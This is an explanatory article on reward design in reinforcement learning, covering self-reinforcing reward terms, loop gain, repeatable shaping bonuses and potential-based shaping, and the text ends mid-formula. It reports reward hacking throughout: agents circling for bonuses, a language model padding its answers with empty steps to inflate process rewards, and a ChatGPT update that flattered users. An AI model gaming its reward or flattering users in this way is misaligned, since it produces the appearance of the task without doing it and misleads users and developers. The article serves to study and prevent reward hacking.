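# Reward terms that grow through feedback and dominate an objective in reinforcement learning

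## Reward terms, weights and feedback: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chat assistants. The designer decides what earns reward, and a single score is often not enough. For example, people want a maths assistant's answers to be short and readable as well as correct. Designers therefore write several scores and add them up. Each score in the sum is called a reward term.

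Some terms reward behaviour that makes the same reward easier to earn again. Such a term can start as a minor correction and grow until it determines what the system learns, while the other terms remain in the formula but no longer affect learning.

### Learning from a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the parts of reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat learning to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature (the state) and turns the heater on or off (the action). The reward is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the temperature. In modern systems it is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts,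 actions that bring reward become more common, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. A rollout is one complete attempt by the current policy, together with its score, and an episode is the stretch of time the attempt covers.

Since the thermostat earns something at every step, its rewards have to go into one total, the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The subscripts indicate steps, and γ is the discount factor, usually just below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. A small reward repeated at every step can therefore outweigh a large one received once.

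Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses a simpler setup. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and the model receives one score for the complete answer. A rollout is therefore one answer to one prompt. Discounting between words would serve no purpose, so implementations usually set γ to 1.

### A reward with several terms

When a designer combines n terms, the reward for a rollout is a weighted sum:

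R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The subscripts index the terms, and each w is a weight, the number that multiplies its term. The term for the main task, such as correctness, is the primary term. Any other term, such as brevity, is an auxiliary term.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model that learned to reason from a reward with two equally weighted terms. One was for accuracy, which a program could check against a known answer or a set of software tests, and the other was for format, which required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. The model got much better at mathematics, but it also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the successor model, the developers added a term for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the target language. This auxiliary term did not grow out of control, but it still slightly reduced performance on the primary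 one. The developers kept it because people could read the result.

A term's weight in the formula can differ from its influence, meaning its real share in what the system learns. Liu, Dong and colleagues report in *GDPO* (2026) that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. OpenAI drew the same distinction in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of a ChatGPT update that had made the model flatter its users. The company believed that several changes, including an extra reward signal from users' ratings, had together weakened the influence of the primary signal. A term has reached dominance when it decides most of what the system learns, whatever its weight.

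### From the score to the update

A reward term's influence comes from how the score changes the policy. OpenAI's teaching page *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes the idea behind policy gradients, the most common family of methods, as raising the probability of actions that lead to a higher return and lowering the probability of those that lead to a lower one. Each update takes the direction in which the network's parameters must move to make an action more likely and multiplies it by a number for how good the action turned out to be. If the number is positive, the action becomes more likely next time, and if it is negative, less likely.

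Most methods set that number to the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than the average. The raw reward is a poor choice because it doesn't show whether an answer beat the alternatives. If every answer scores between 8 and 10, the update raises the probability of all of them, including the worst. Lambert explains that subtracting an average of this kind leaves the expected update unchanged but makes individual updates much less noisy.

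Older methods train a second network to estimate the average. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The current policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer competes with its own group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, Rᵢ is its reward, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Shao and colleagues used 64 answers per question, and DeepSeek-AI used 16. Suppose a group has four answers, and the one correct answer earns 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Some later variants subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

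If all four answers have the right format, a format term adds the same amount to every reward and to the mean, so subtracting the mean removes it from every advantage. A term with a large weight can therefore have no effect on the policy's update for a given prompt, while a term with a small weight that varies between answers determines which answers the update makes more likely.

Many set-ups also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference copy. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The heavier the penalty, the closer the policy stays to the copy and the less influence the reward has. According to Lambert, many projects that train models to reason have switched the penalty off.

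### A component that reinforces itself

The usual reference for self-reinforcing terms is a paragraph in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper lists six ways an objective can go wrong. One is a feedback loop, which it describes as an objective function with "a component that can reinforce itself". The component grows until it drowns out or severely distorts what the designer meant the objective to represent. The paper's example is an advertising system that shows popular advertisements in larger type.

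They class this as a special case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. Exam results, for instance, give some indication of what a student knows, until the pressure to score well makes cheating worthwhile. In the special case, the link between measure and goal breaks because the measure contains a part that amplifies itself.

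There is decent evidence that Goodhart's law doesn't depend on amplification. A measure can fail under optimisation pressure without any feedback loop, though it often doesn't fail. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) built thousands of small artificial environments, drew a true reward and a set of imperfect stand-ins (proxies) for each, and optimised the proxies harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward began to fall at some point while the proxy kept improving. Every proxy was a fixed function that nothing in the environment could inflate. The percentage depends on how the experimenters drew their rewards, so it shouldn't carry much weight outside grids and random networks of states.

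*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant, by which optimising a proxy can fail to serve the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional kind is mild and occurs because the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In the extremal kind, optimisation moves the system outside the range in which the correlation held. A reward term that reinforces itself seems most likely to lead to the extremal kind, because each round of feedback moves the policy further from the conditions under which the designer chose the weights.

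The 2016 paragraph is a loose definition. It includes no experiment, no rate of growth, and no threshold at which a component counts as having drowned out the rest. Amodei and colleagues were also not very worried about the systems of their day, where testers could spot a broken loop and the cost was some lost revenue. They expected more trouble from complicated rewards and from agents that act over long periods.

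### Reward hacking

All six of their failures are called reward hacking, which in ordinary use means raising the measured reward while doing worse at what the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A pair of reward functions, one true and one a proxy, is hackable if some policy has a higher expected return than another under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward.

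They illustrate it with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two scores 0, although the owner values these at 1 and 2. The proxy and the true reward rank the two outcomes in opposite orders, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, no such reversal exists, and the pair is unhackable.

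Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only when one of them is constant. Practically every useful proxy fails this test, so failing it is little indication of how much harm to expect. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a looser definition. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and they count it as hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse by the true reward than the base policy did.

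These definitions compare policies but don't describe how a system gets from one policy to another. Suppose the task term alone is the true reward. Policy A earns 1.0 on the task and 0.1 on an auxiliary term, for a total of 1.1. Policy B earns 0.9 and 0.3, for a total of 1.2. B has the higher total even though it does the task worse, so the pair is hackable even without a feedback loop. A loop affects whether training moves the system from A to B, how fast, and how far past B it goes.

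Many cases of reward hacking involve no feedback loop. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can simply close its eyes once. Amplification can also be harmless or even intended, as when correct answers earn reward and so become more common. It becomes a problem when the amplified term isn't the one that measures the task.

### Loop gain

A term can also dominate without growing. If a designer gives brevity a weight of 5 and correctness a weight of 1, short wrong answers will outscore long right ones in the first batch. Anyone who looks at the scores will see the problem, and lowering the brevity weight fixes it. A term that grows because of the behaviour it rewards looks harmless in the first batch, and nobody can find the problem by reading the weights.

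Whether a term in a feedback loop keeps growing or settles depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one pass round the loop multiplies the term. Suppose the task term stays at 1 and an auxiliary term starts at 0.1. With a gain of 1.2, the auxiliary term grows by 20% each round and passes the task term in the 13th. It would shrink towards zero with a gain of 0.8, but if something outside the loop also adds a constant 0.1 each round, it rises and levels off at 0.5, the solution of x = 0.8x + 0.1.

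| Rounds completed | Gain 1.2 | Gain 0.8, plus 0.1 each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 1.07 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 9.54 | 0.50 |

The term that eventually settles is the larger of the two for the first eight rounds, so anyone who judged by size in round five would worry about the wrong one. By round 25 the runaway term makes up about nine tenths of the total reward, although its growth rate never changed.

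A gain below 1 guarantees that a term settles, but it may settle too high. The resting level is the constant input divided by (1 − gain), so with a gain of 0.95 the same input of 0.1 leads to a level of 2, twice the task term. Cutting the weight of a runaway term may only delay its growth past the task term. If the term with gain 1.2 starts at 0.05 instead of 0.1, it passes the task term in the 17th round, four rounds later. This assumes that the gain stays the same. In a training loop, cutting the weight also reduces the term's influence on the advantages, so the gain may fall, and a large enough cut could bring it below 1.

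Real reward terms don't grow forever. A format score usually has a maximum, and a designer can cap other terms too. A capped term then grows as the policy earns the maximum in more of its rollouts. The task term doesn't stay at 1 either. If it falls while the auxiliary term rises towards its cap, the process is a takeover, and the auxiliary term overtakes the task term sooner than in the table.

### Where a loop can close

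Feedback can make a reward term grow in four places. Within an episode, an action that earns the term can restore the conditions for earning it again. Amodei and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot that makes messes so that it can clean them up. During training, each update makes the rewarded behaviour more common, so the next batch of rollouts contains more of it to reward. The reward calculation can also depend on the policy's own outputs. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) measures this coupling in models that learn from rewards based on their own answers. Among users and in data, a deployed system changes what people see, click and approve of, and those reactions are then used as the reward for its successor.

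## Bonuses that can be collected again and again

A task that gives reward only at the end can be nearly impossible to learn. If no rollout reaches the goal, every rollout scores zero and there is nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add bonuses for progress or for useful events along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, often helps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a coding model that kept producing groups of answers that all scored zero, until the developers added points for steps such as editing a file or running the tests. The points let training progress, but the model then made more edits and ran more tests without fixing the bug.

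An agent can earn a bonus repeatedly if it can get back to where it was before it earned the bonus. If the bonus is large enough, the best policy is to keep collecting it and never finish the task.

### What a repeated bonus is worth

Suppose one lap takes L steps and pays a bonus c on its last step. Let V be the discounted value of circling forever. The first bonus arrives L − 1 steps after the start, so it is worth cγᴸ⁻¹. After L steps the agent is back where it began, with the same V ahead of it, which from the start is worth γᴸV. So

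V = cγᴸ⁻¹ + γᴸV, and therefore V = cγᴸ⁻¹ / (1 − γᴸ)

A bonus of c collected every L steps forms the settling loop from the previous section, with a gain of γᴸ and a constant input of cγᴸ⁻¹. A bonus of 1 every 10 steps has a total discounted value of about 9.6 when the discount factor γ is 0.99 and about 99.6 when γ is 0.999.

Now add a goal that pays 50 once, on the 20th step, and ends the episode. Its value is 50γ¹⁹.

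| Discount factor | Circling forever | Going to the goal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 6.8 | Goal |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 41.3 | Goal |
| 0.998 | 49.6 | 48.1 | Circling |
| 0.999 | 99.6 | 49.1 | Circling |

The goal is the better choice for discount factors between about 0.68 and just under 0.998, and the loop is better outside that range. Below 0.68, which is far lower than the values in common use, a goal 20 steps away counts for almost nothing. To beat the loop, the goal's reward would have to be about 12 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 101 at 0.999. Raising the discount factor to make a distant goal count for more can therefore produce an agent that never goes to the goal.

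With a discount factor of 0.999, making one lap before heading for the goal earns 0.99 but lowers the discounted value of the goal reward by 0.49, because that reward comes ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lap earns 0.91 and lowers that value by 3.95. After the lap the agent faces the same choice again, so if one lap is worth making, so is every later one.

Even with a time limit, an agent may spend most of an episode collecting the bonus. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, rewards are not discounted and the agent knows how many steps remain, the best policy is to make 98 laps and then go to the goal in the last 20 steps. This is true whether the goal reward is 500 or 5,000, because the laps don't reduce it as long as the agent arrives in time.

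### The bicycle, the footballer and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains that an agent learned to balance without a bonus, purely from a penalty for falling over, after about 500 falls on average.

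The reward for getting closer to the goal caused the problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reports that the agent circled the goal at varying distances and collected reward indefinitely without arriving. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the agent as riding in small circles near the goal.

A bicycle can gain reward by riding in circles only if it loses fewer points riding away from the goal than it earns riding back. Suppose it earns 1 point for each metre closer and loses nothing for each metre further away. Far from the goal, each lap of a circle brings the bicycle closer by roughly one diameter and takes it away again by the same distance. The lap is π diameters long, so circling earns points at about a third of the rate of riding straight. But the straight ride stops earning points after 1,000 metres, so circling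 overtakes it after about 3,140 metres unless reaching the goal earns a large reward.

Randløv and Alstrøm report that they solved the combined task, so the circling can't have been their final result. Neither retelling describes how they changed the reward. If the agent lost as much reward for each metre it moved away from the goal as it gained for each metre toward it, a full circle would earn zero total reward, before discounting.

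The football story is usually attributed to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. As *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* retells it, a robot earned a bonus for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. This loop is close to the shortest possible, with one step to touch the ball and one to let go. If a touch earns a tenth of the reward for a goal and γ is 0.99, vibrating forever has a discounted value of about 5 goals, while scoring every 100 steps is worth only about 0.6. Ng and colleagues traced well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that are not differences in a potential function, which assigns a number to each state. Their general remedy was to build bonuses from such differences.

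OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets again and again, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

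OpenAI did not report a fixed version. It suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or training on many similar games so that the system could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. It thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the circling.

By OpenAI's account, the score had no separate term for progress round the course, so the targets had little or nothing to outweigh. DeepMind (2020) presents the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which makes the case sound more like dominance than it was. The boat shows that a repeatable reward can lead to circling, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when such a reward competes with a task term. A competing term might not have needed to be very large. Leaving discounting aside, if a boat that finished scored as much as the average human, a finishing bonus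 of a little over a fifth of that score would have made up the difference.

In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the agent would have circled forever on a track without the lagoon. The loop depended on the targets' positions and on their reappearance, neither of which is in the reward function, so a designer who checked only that function would have missed it.

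### How small a bonus can do this

The formula for V suggests that reducing the bonus enough would fix the problem. Marklund and colleagues show how small the bonus may have to be, using an example with three states in a row. The first state gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. The second is a stepping stone that gives a reward of −1 per step, and the agent can stay there indefinitely. The third is the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the first state, so the right policy is to keep moving.

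Suppose the designer adds a bonus of M/20 for every step the agent spends on the stepping stone, to encourage progress. Moving on earns M, but then the agent waits about 1/ε steps for its next chance. With ε at 1/100, moving on averages about M/97 per step, so staying earns nearly five times as much. Staying gives more reward whenever ε is below 1/19. An agent that stays gets a true reward of −1 at every step, which is the worst average any policy can get here.

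They also prove that if the reward in this example mixes a state's true reward with any fixed, positive share of its value, the best policy under the mixed reward is to sit on the stepping stone forever, provided M is large enough and ε small enough. A state's value is the reward expected to follow from it. A reward based on people's judgements can contain this mixture because people tend to approve of a state for what it leads to.

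The proof covers only these three states. Marklund and colleagues expect the same trouble wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a stepping stone is easy to revisit, as is true of many tasks. They cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent played the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function that the system had learned. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Completing the level ends the game and all further reward, but the agent can return to the top of the ladder at any time. The trained agent stayed on the top rung, although nobody had written a bonus for the ladder.

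### Survival bonuses and step penalties

A bonus for every step survived is a loop with L = 1, so V becomes c/(1 − γ). These bonuses are common in training robots to walk, where the episode often ends if the robot falls.

Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright and another 0.5 if it also moves forward. If γ is 0.99 and standing still carries no risk of falling, standing still is worth 100. Walking earns 1.5 per step, but with a 1% risk of falling at each step its value is 1.5 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 75. Walking is better only if the risk is below about 0.5%. An untrained robot falls much more often than that, so early training favours standing still, which gives the robot no practice at walking.

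In the version of the bicycle story in lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the agent earns a bonus for balancing and risks a fall if it turns towards the goal, so it may keep going in circles. This version illustrates a survival bonus well, but its historical accuracy is doubtful because Randløv described an agent that learned to balance from a penalty alone.

A penalty for every step has the opposite effect. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the usual reason for adding one, which is that a small negative reward at each step pushes an agent in a race to reach the finish line quickly. But the penalty makes any quick ending attractive. In a race that takes 200 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step and a reward of 10 for finishing, an agent that finishes totals −10 without discounting. If a crash also ends the episode, an agent that drives into a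 wall on the fifth step totals −0.5. Finishing would be the better choice only if its reward exceeded 19.5. Applying the penalty for all the remaining steps after a crash would also fix the problem, since crashing would then total −20.

Both effects occur only if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. If every episode runs for the same number of steps, a constant per-step bonus or penalty adds the same total to every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

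### Monsters, shields and flowers

*AI Finds A Way* includes several newer cases in which a repeatable reward outweighed the reward for the task. Most of the accounts come from the researchers involved. Dharna and colleagues chose the cases because they were surprising, so the collection is weak evidence of how often this happens.

One example comes from a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and carrying it back to the surface. Agents win too rarely for winning to be a usable reward, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels, where killing monsters gave them a steady supply of points, rather than descending.

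In 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues built a StarCraft benchmark in which teams of agents fight small battles and are rewarded for damaging an enemy's health or shields. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. The agents learned to delay killing Protoss units, wait for their shields to recover and then shoot them again. A dead enemy yields no further reward, so the reward for damage discouraged the victory it was meant to encourage. The researchers later fixed this.

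Whidden's agent for the game *Pokémon Red* (2024) earned a bonus whenever the screen looked different enough from every screen in its memory. The agent soon left its starting room, but then got stuck in the first town, at a spot where animated water, flowers and people walking about kept producing screens different enough to earn the bonus. After Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be, the agent explored the rest of the map.

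A designer can also try to prevent the loop. *ELLA* (2021), a method that rewards agents for completing small instructions on the way to a larger task, caps the bonus for each instruction in each episode and cites the bicycle example as the reason. A cap works when the program can tell that the agent is repeating itself. Whidden's bonus was also meant to reward each sight only once, but it failed because the program counted every ripple on the water as a new sight.

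## Potential-based shaping: rewards that cancel over a loop

The bicycle agent would have had no reason to ride in circles if moving away from the goal had cancelled the reward it earned for moving closer. Bonuses built from differences in potential between states work this way, and Ng and colleagues proved that adding them doesn't change which policy is best.

Let Φ(s) be the potential of state s, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

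F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward, where γ is the agent's own discount factor.

### Four squares in a row

Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture on Ng and colleagues illustrates the rule with four squares in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each move left or right earns −1, the step from the fourth square to the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right, moving right earns 2 and moving left still earns −1. Each trip back and forth then earns 1 point, so the agent maximizes its total reward by never reaching the goal.

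In the potential-based version, the squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A move right still earns 3 extra, but a move left now loses 3. A trip back and forth costs 2, exactly as in the original task. These are the totals for an agent that starts on the first square:

| Trips back and forth before finishing | Original reward | With 3 points per move right | With potential-based bonus |
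|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 1 | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 10 | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| 100 | −103 | 206 | −94 |

The potential-based total is always higher than the original by 9, the goal's potential minus the starting square's. Going straight to the goal therefore remains the best choice.

Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's own account of the bicycle experiment, in which they confirm that they didn't punish the agent for driving away from the goal. According to that account, the agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In later retellings, it circles the goal instead.

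### The proof

Take any rollout that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted total of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as the rollout continues, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

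The proof in Klassen's lecture uses the Bellman equation instead. This equation describes Q\*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

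The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, so the equation is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Since a Bellman equation with γ below 1 has only one solution, Q\* − Φ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task. Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so the best action doesn't change. Shaping also subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every policy, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is equally close to optimal in the original.

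With discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop don't add up to exactly zero. If γ is 0.99 and an agent stands still in a state with a potential of −10, each step earns −9.9 + 10 = 0.1. This looks like a survival bonus, and its discounted total is 10 if the agent stays forever. But an agent that walks away also collects a discounted total of 10 from shaping in the long run, so shaping gives no advantage to standing still.

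The discount factor in F has to match the agent's. If the designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward while the agent discounts at 0.99, the terms don't fully cancel. The remainder changes the ranking of policies in the same way as a bonus of 1% of the next state's potential at every step, and an agent can collect that bonus by staying where the potential is high.

### What shaping changes

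A potential can't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy much easier to find. Ideally, the potential of each state would equal the best expected return available from it. The best action would then have an expected shaped reward of zero, and every worse action would have a negative one, so the agent could choose the best action by comparing expected rewards one step ahead. Nobody knows these values in advance, but a rough estimate can help.

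Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the estimated number of steps left, which they calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Agents learned faster with this potential, or with half of it, than with none. In a second task, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag.

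*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that shaping with a potential Φ has the same effect as changing a learner's initial estimates. The proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. It compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Given the same experiences, the two tables change by the same amounts. The first learner's update includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as a reward. The second learner's update includes the same quantity because its estimates start Φ(s′) higher in the next state, which the update discounts by γ, and Φ(s) higher in the current state. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so learners that choose by comparing actions behave identically.

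A fixed potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. A bad guess can still slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when an agent has to find a goal, starting estimates that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

### The sense in which the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus that isn't a difference in potential makes a worse policy optimal in some task. A designer who knows exactly how a particular environment responds to each action may still find other bonuses that are safe there. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the converse by showing that potentials remain the only safe additive form even if the bonus only has to be safe in a much smaller set of environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes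 all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

A constant bonus of c per step is harmless in an episode that never ends, because it has the potential-based form. If every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), then F is exactly c. For example, a survival bonus of 1 with γ at 0.99 corresponds to a potential of −100 in every state.

### Episodes that end

When an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can mislead an agent choosing between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the state before them has a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore picks the first state, despite its reward of 0, whenever γ is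 above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The last shaping reward then subtracts all the potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero, but this leaves the same problem one step earlier, because the total then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state. The zero-potential rule also applies when an episode reaches its time limit in an ordinary state. That state's potential counts as zero for that rollout, even though it keeps its usual value in rollouts that pass through it.

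For the walking robot with a survival bonus of 1, setting the final potential to zero gives a fall a reward of 0 − (−100) = 100, which equals all the bonuses the robot would have collected by staying up. The bonus no longer gives the robot a reason to stand still, but it also doesn't teach the robot to avoid falling, so the ordinary reward has to do that.

In the row of squares, the goal's potential of 9 did no harm. Grześ shows that without discounting, any potential is safe as long as all final states share it. With discounting, a shared positive potential would reward the agent for finishing sooner.

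### Potentials that change, and rewards that were wrong to begin with

Designers don't always know a good potential in advance, and some systems learn one during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the program uses each state's potential as it was when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time of arrival in s, and t′ is the time of arrival in s′. The sum cancels as before because the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one that was added when it arrived. The potential doesn't have to converge, contrary to what some researchers had thought, and Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with random potentials that kept changing. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, since initial values can't reflect later changes in the potential.

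A small programming error can make looping rewarding again. If the program looks up both potentials anew at every move, any fall in a state's potential between arrival and departure becomes extra reward. A potential that drops by 1 at each visit would then give the agent about 1 point per visit.

The guarantee is also weaker when several agents learn at once. Shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the outcomes in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. But Devlin and Kudenko explain that it can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

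Potential-based shaping can't repair a bad reward, because it preserves the ranking of all policies, even when the wrong policy ranks first. Adding a potential for progress round the course would not have changed the racing boat's best policy, because the targets the boat looped to hit were part of the game score itself. For the same reason, an auxiliary term meant to change which policy is best can't be potential-based. For example, a designer can't use a potential to make a shorter correct answer beat a longer one.

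### When language models earn reward for each step

When a language model solves a maths problem in steps, designers often want to reward good steps as well as correct answers. They can score each step with a second network, called a process reward model. Using these scores as potentials in Ng's strict form would have no effect on GRPO with whole-answer rewards. All the answers in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping would change their totals by the same amount and leave their advantages unchanged. Designers have therefore tried other ways of combining step scores, and the simplest is to add them up.

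Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A correct answer earned 5 points and each step up to 1. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Training on correctness alone raised this to 30.6%. When they added the summed step scores, accuracy was 11.2% after the first pass through the training data, and performance worsened in later passes.

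The model had learned to pad its answers. They opened with steps such as "Understand pattern.", which scored 0.98, and continued with steps containing a single word or an emoji. In one example the total reached 146. Even a step reading "nothing" scored 0.13, so 39 such steps would earn more than a correct answer. As with the robot touching the football, the agent can repeat the rewarded action immediately.

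Gao and colleagues tested two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0) for a chosen threshold η. Steps that score at least η get zero and the rest get a penalty, so no step can raise the total. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets zero, since the correctness reward already covers it. The later scores cancel in the sum, which leaves the first step's score plus the reward for correctness.

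Delta resembles a potential difference but doesn't have Ng's guarantee, because the total still depends on the first step, which the model writes. The dependence is small here, since the first step can earn at most 1 point and a correct answer earns 5. From any later step, the return is that step's own score plus the correctness reward, so it doesn't depend on how many steps follow.

The model reached 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta, and 31.4% with both. Training no longer collapsed, but the best version beat training on correctness alone by less than one percentage point. Results were similar for larger and stronger models, though for one of them Clip and Delta together did slightly worse than correctness alone on this measure. The study is good evidence that summing step scores can ruin training, but its evidence that the repaired scores improve on correctness alone is much weaker.

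Two obvious remedies did poorly when Gao and colleagues tested them on correct solutions they had padded by hand. With a fixed penalty per step, some padded solutions still scored higher than the originals. Dividing the total reward by the number of steps also failed in one test, where repeating the final sentence enough times raised the average.

### Taking the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed judging an answer by its lowest-scoring step. People already used this rule to choose the best of several finished answers, and Cheng and colleagues brought it into training. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and the steps after it get zero. In practice they multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

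rᵢ\* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

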